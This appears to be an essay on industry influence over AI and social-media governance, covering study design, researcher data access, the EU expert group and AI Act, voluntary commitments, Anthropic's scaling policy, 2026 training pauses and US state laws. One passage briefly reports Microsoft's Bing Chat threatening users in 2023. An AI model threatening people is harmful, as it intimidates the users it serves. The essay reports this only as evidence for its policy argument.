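Bias can also enter through the design of a study. Researchers choose whom to study, for how long, what to measure and how strong a result must be before they report it as an effect. In many experiments on social media, people give up a platform for a few weeks. If harm builds up over years, a short break may undo little of it, and the experiment will make the platform look safer than it is. Researchers may use this design without intending that result, because people who have never used social media are hard to find.

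The choice of statistical standard can matter just as much. Before the 2020 US election, Meta and a group of academics ran an experiment in which some users stopped using its platform. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6 per cent in that group, with a p-value of 0.015. This means that if leaving the platform had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 1.5 per cent of the time. Researchers commonly accept a result as significant when p is below 0.05, so this one meets that standard.

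But the researchers had tested many outcomes. In 20 tests where there is no real effect, about one can be expected to give a p below 0.05 by chance. The team therefore applied a correction, which turned the raw p of 0.015 into a corrected value, or q, of 0.076. This means that if they accepted every result at least as strong as this one, about 7.6 per cent of those results could be expected to be false alarms. That was above their limit of 5 per cent, so they classed the effect on votes as not significant.

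The effect on votes is therefore statistically significant before correction for multiple tests but not after it. The corrected result would still be significant at a threshold of 0.10, which Meta's researchers had used without such a correction in an earlier study that found benefits for well-being. Correcting for multiple tests is good practice, and the two studies were years apart, so the comparison doesn't prove that anyone chose the stricter rule to protect Meta. But it shows why a company should not be able to use a lenient standard for benefits and a strict one for harms. A q of 0.076 is also not evidence that the platform had no effect on votes, although headline writers can easily present it that way.

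### Who gets the data

Benkler wanted governments to make companies share data. For some years after he wrote, researchers instead lost much of the access that companies had given them voluntarily. Platforms had begun to restrict this access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' personal data. Meta later closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow misinformation, and X ended affordable access for academics. X told some academics to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month.

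Meta's collaboration with academics on the 2020 election was a partial exception, since it let them run experiments they could never have run alone. But Meta had to approve every design, and the two academics in charge, who already had ties to the company, could recruit only people who had taken part in an earlier Meta data project. The project's independent observer called this arrangement "independence by permission".

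During the study period Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the researchers did not disclose when they first published. The measures could have affected all groups of users, so the comparison between them may still hold, but the results are a poor guide to ordinary times. If Meta had already removed much of the worst material, switching off its algorithm would seem to make less difference than it normally would. In *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, critics of the collaboration also object that academics relied on Meta's own systems for classifying content, which makes the findings hard for others to replicate.

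In a newer project, Meta is giving four academic teams data on teenagers' use of its platform, but the teams still may not request the specific posts that the teenagers saw. Meta's own staff, who had looked at content, found that "eating disorder adjacent" material made up 10.5 per cent of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3 per cent for other teenagers. The outside teams could not have found this with the data they will receive.

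The European Union has come closest to what Benkler asked for. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to get data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They apply to a national regulator, not to the company. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Their research must concern what the Act calls systemic risks, such as threats to elections or children. If the regulator approves, the company must provide the data, though it can ask for changes to the request for reasons such as security or trade secrets.

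Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. That month, Bak-Coleman and colleagues called the Act an essential first step but said its effectiveness remained to be seen. They wanted secure facilities like those that hold US census data, with independent boards deciding who may enter, which is close to Benkler's idea of protected databases. To do what Benkler wanted for AI, the Act would also have to cover more than very large platforms and search engines. A researcher who wants an AI developer's internal records generally still has to ask the developer.

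## Whether companies' own rules have held since 2019

For most of the period since 2019, AI developers have been governed mainly by rules they wrote themselves, although European researchers now have a legal right to demand data from large platforms. Benkler's warning implies a prediction about such rules. Evidence would support it if companies dropped their rules once these became expensive, if industry members weakened the advice of public panels, or if voluntary promises delayed binding law. Evidence would weigh against it if companies accepted costly limits that nobody could enforce, or if legislatures passed binding laws despite the companies' lobbying. A binding law is ambiguous evidence, because it suggests that companies are less powerful than he feared but is also the remedy he asked for.

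### The expert group that lost its red lines

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI and then recommend policy. Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society in slides for a panel at the European Parliament. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta also included lobby associations, which brought industry's share to 26, or half the group. The chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP.

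The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. The two held workshops and drew up a list. Industry members then pressed to have the term removed, and the guidelines of April 2019 contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". They refer instead to "tensions" between principles, which companies should weigh and document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

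This account comes from people who lost the argument, and even in their version industry was not the only influence. Bergmann himself worked for a company. Two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, had threatened to leave the group over a different passage, about long-term risks such as conscious machines. That passage was reduced to a footnote. In an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise of which he was "not proud", but also the best in the world on the subject.

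The group had also suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would be late. This delayed talk of binding rules for some months, which fits Metzinger's charge of ethics washing, but nobody has shown that anyone planned the delay.

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and some of the deleted lines came back as law.

| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act |
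|---|---|
| Scoring citizens on their behaviour | Ban, in force since February 2025 |
| Identifying people automatically by their faces | Ban on live use by police in public places, with exceptions |
| AI systems that operate in disguise | No general ban, but a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Research on autonomous weapons | None, because the Act does not cover military AI |

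Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the threshold of computing power above which a model counts as advanced. The Act still regulates general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act is the best evidence since 2019 that industry's strong presence on a panel need not decide the law that follows.

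It took almost six years to get from the guidelines to the first enforceable bans, and the pressure continued after the Act passed. A code of practice was meant to spell out the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. According to Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, industry helped draft the code, and its protections for human rights grew weaker at each stage until they became optional. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Companies had lobbied for relief, but the technical standards they needed to comply were also late, so it is hard to say how much of the proposed delay was due to lobbying.

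The panel may also have mattered less than either side supposed. When the Commission published its plans for AI in February 2020, two of the panel's ethicists complained in Tagesspiegel Background that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts (*Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*).

### Counting capture

A single panel cannot show how common such influence is. Birhane and colleagues tried to find out by searching 100 news articles for the 27 "mechanisms" of capture they had listed, including lobbying, private meetings and the "revolving door" through which people move between government and company jobs. They found 249 instances.

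The total depends heavily on which articles the researchers read. Twenty-five came from a collection they had assembled on regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of the international AI summits of 2023 to 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the hand-picked articles and 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. Companies are unlikely to have lobbied less in the weeks that Reuters was covering. Lobbying mostly happens out of sight, and a news agency reports it only when a journalist learns of it.

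The labels also required considerable judgement. Two researchers read each article separately, and in 35 of the 100 they chose no mechanism in common, settling their differences by discussion. Their list of mechanisms is also broad. It includes ignoring existing copyright or privacy law, which is serious but does not show that anyone has captured a regulator. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their work is a useful catalogue of tactics, but their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency goes further than the count supports.

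Wei and colleagues, who define capture more strictly, cite figures on access that are easier to interpret. Industry organisations hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, and 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held that year were with industry. These figures show who gets to speak to officials, but the EU still passed a law that many of the companies in those meetings had opposed.

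### What happened to the promises

In 2018, after an outcry over Project Maven, its contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, Google let the contract lapse and published its AI Principles, as EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recounts. According to Data Center Dynamics, the things Google said it would not build included weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance technology "violating internationally acceptable norms".

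On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. According to Fortune (2025), a spokesperson asked about the change referred the news agency AFP to a company blog post. The post, Google's *Responsible AI*, refers to a global competition for AI leadership and argues that democracies should lead. It does not mention weapons or surveillance. Google still promises to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to check that a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks.

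Benkler's complaint was about who decides, and Google adopted and dropped the ban on its own, just as it had opened and closed its ethics council. People who had relied on the promise for nearly seven years had no way to hold the company to it. There is still a reasonable case for dropping the ban, because elected governments are responsible for defence, and a company that refuses to work for them is not obviously serving the public better than one that agrees.

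In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed eight commitments drawn up with the White House, which they intended to follow until regulations on the same subjects came into force. To check whether the companies had kept these commitments, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no questions in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question described.

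OpenAI scored 25 out of 30 and Apple 4, and the average was a little over half. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. Eleven companies scored nothing for protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average for that commitment was 17 per cent. (One passage of the paper gives 23 per cent, but the individual scores it reports are too low for that.)

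A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments, since only one of the eight required public reporting and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security measures. Some high scores are equally weak evidence, because companies that made no image or audio models automatically passed the questions on watermarking. The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what any company did. Wang and colleagues do establish that the White House set up no way of checking compliance. More than a year after most of the companies had signed, outsiders could not tell whether they had kept their commitments.

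Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was more exact than either of these, so it is easier to see when the company changed course. The first version, from September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. On 24 February 2026, the company published a third version without that commitment, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. It had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

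The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Anthropic could reply that it had always called the policy voluntary and had announced the change openly. But its explanation for the change supports Benkler's warning better than an accusation of bad faith would. If a company that wants to keep a safety rule cannot do so while its rivals have none, then good intentions are not enough, and a public authority has to set rules that bind them all.

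### The pauses of 2026

Nine months later, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. This was close to what Anthropic had stopped promising to do. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

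Benkler's warning would not lead us to expect Anthropic to wait, since nobody could have forced it to and waiting was expensive. OpenAI had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, but that is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint. A research model had just gained limited access to the internet, so continuing would have been hard to defend.

The public may have gained much less from Anthropic's six-week delay than the company gave up. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and when one company stops alone, its competitors keep working. The estimate comes from a model with many assumptions, but it could be off by a fair amount and still be far below six weeks.

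Some of the companies' own staff were not reassured. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Former employees know things that outsiders don't, but readers can't check their judgement any more easily than the company's.

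Amodei also asked for legislation. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his proposals include compulsory risk assessments, audits, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. The evaluators would give outsiders much of the access that Benkler wanted. Still, a company is proposing the rules for its own industry. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, which costs them little and forces competitors to catch up. Amodei's proposals could still be good, but legislators have reason to ask what he left out.

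### Laws that enforce a company's own rules

Several recent arrangements fall between self-governance and ordinary regulation. The weakest is the accord that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under the accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. The accord is voluntary, like the commitments of 2023, which were supposed to last only until regulation replaced them. Congress might not have passed a law in the meantime even without the 2023 commitments, so they did not necessarily cause the delay.

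American states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028. Companies that ignore their own frameworks now risk a penalty, unlike in 2019.

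Companies still write their own frameworks. Suppose a developer's framework says that it will stop training if a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the model reaches that point and the developer continues training, California can sue. But if the developer expects this to happen, it can remove the commitment first. SB 53 then requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the training can go ahead. Because the law lets a company change its own rule, the most important decision remains with the company. The penalties are also modest. New York's Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

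According to GovAI, company policies served as a foundation for the California and New York laws and the EU's AI Act. Legislators may have borrowed the best material available. In Benkler's terms, this borrowing is input if legislators were free to depart from the policies, and the Illinois audits suggest that they sometimes do.

### What only the companies know

The usual defence of all this is that nobody else understands the technology well enough to write the rules, which is partly true. *Law Proofing the Future* points out that officials need technical fluency even to ask meaningful questions about AI, and warns that lawmakers who act in haste can expose the public to capture while trying to protect it. Birhane and colleagues, by contrast, list the claim that lawmakers misunderstand technology among the stories that companies tell to justify their influence. A company may repeat the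 claim because it is useful, and lawmakers may still lack the knowledge they need.

But much of what looks like companies' expertise is access to their own records. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, Bing Chat, that sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues recount that the company fixed the faults and moved on without ever publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Many outside researchers could have understood such a report, but only Microsoft had the records needed to write it. Wei and colleagues recommend that governments hire people with the relevant skills and pay for public computing facilities. Hiring experts, however, will not give governments records that a company prefers to keep.

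OpenAI and Anthropic have let a US government institute test their models directly, which shows that officials can do this testing when they have access. But the two companies gave that access by agreement, and most other signatories of the 2023 commitments had made no similar arrangement by the end of 2024.

A lack of evidence can also be used to justify not regulating. Casper and colleagues describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research whenever regulation was near, and they see a similarity in recent demands for firm evidence before anyone regulates AI. They propose starting with laws that produce the evidence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has taken both approaches. In 2024 he vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and said that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires companies to report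 serious incidents to the state.
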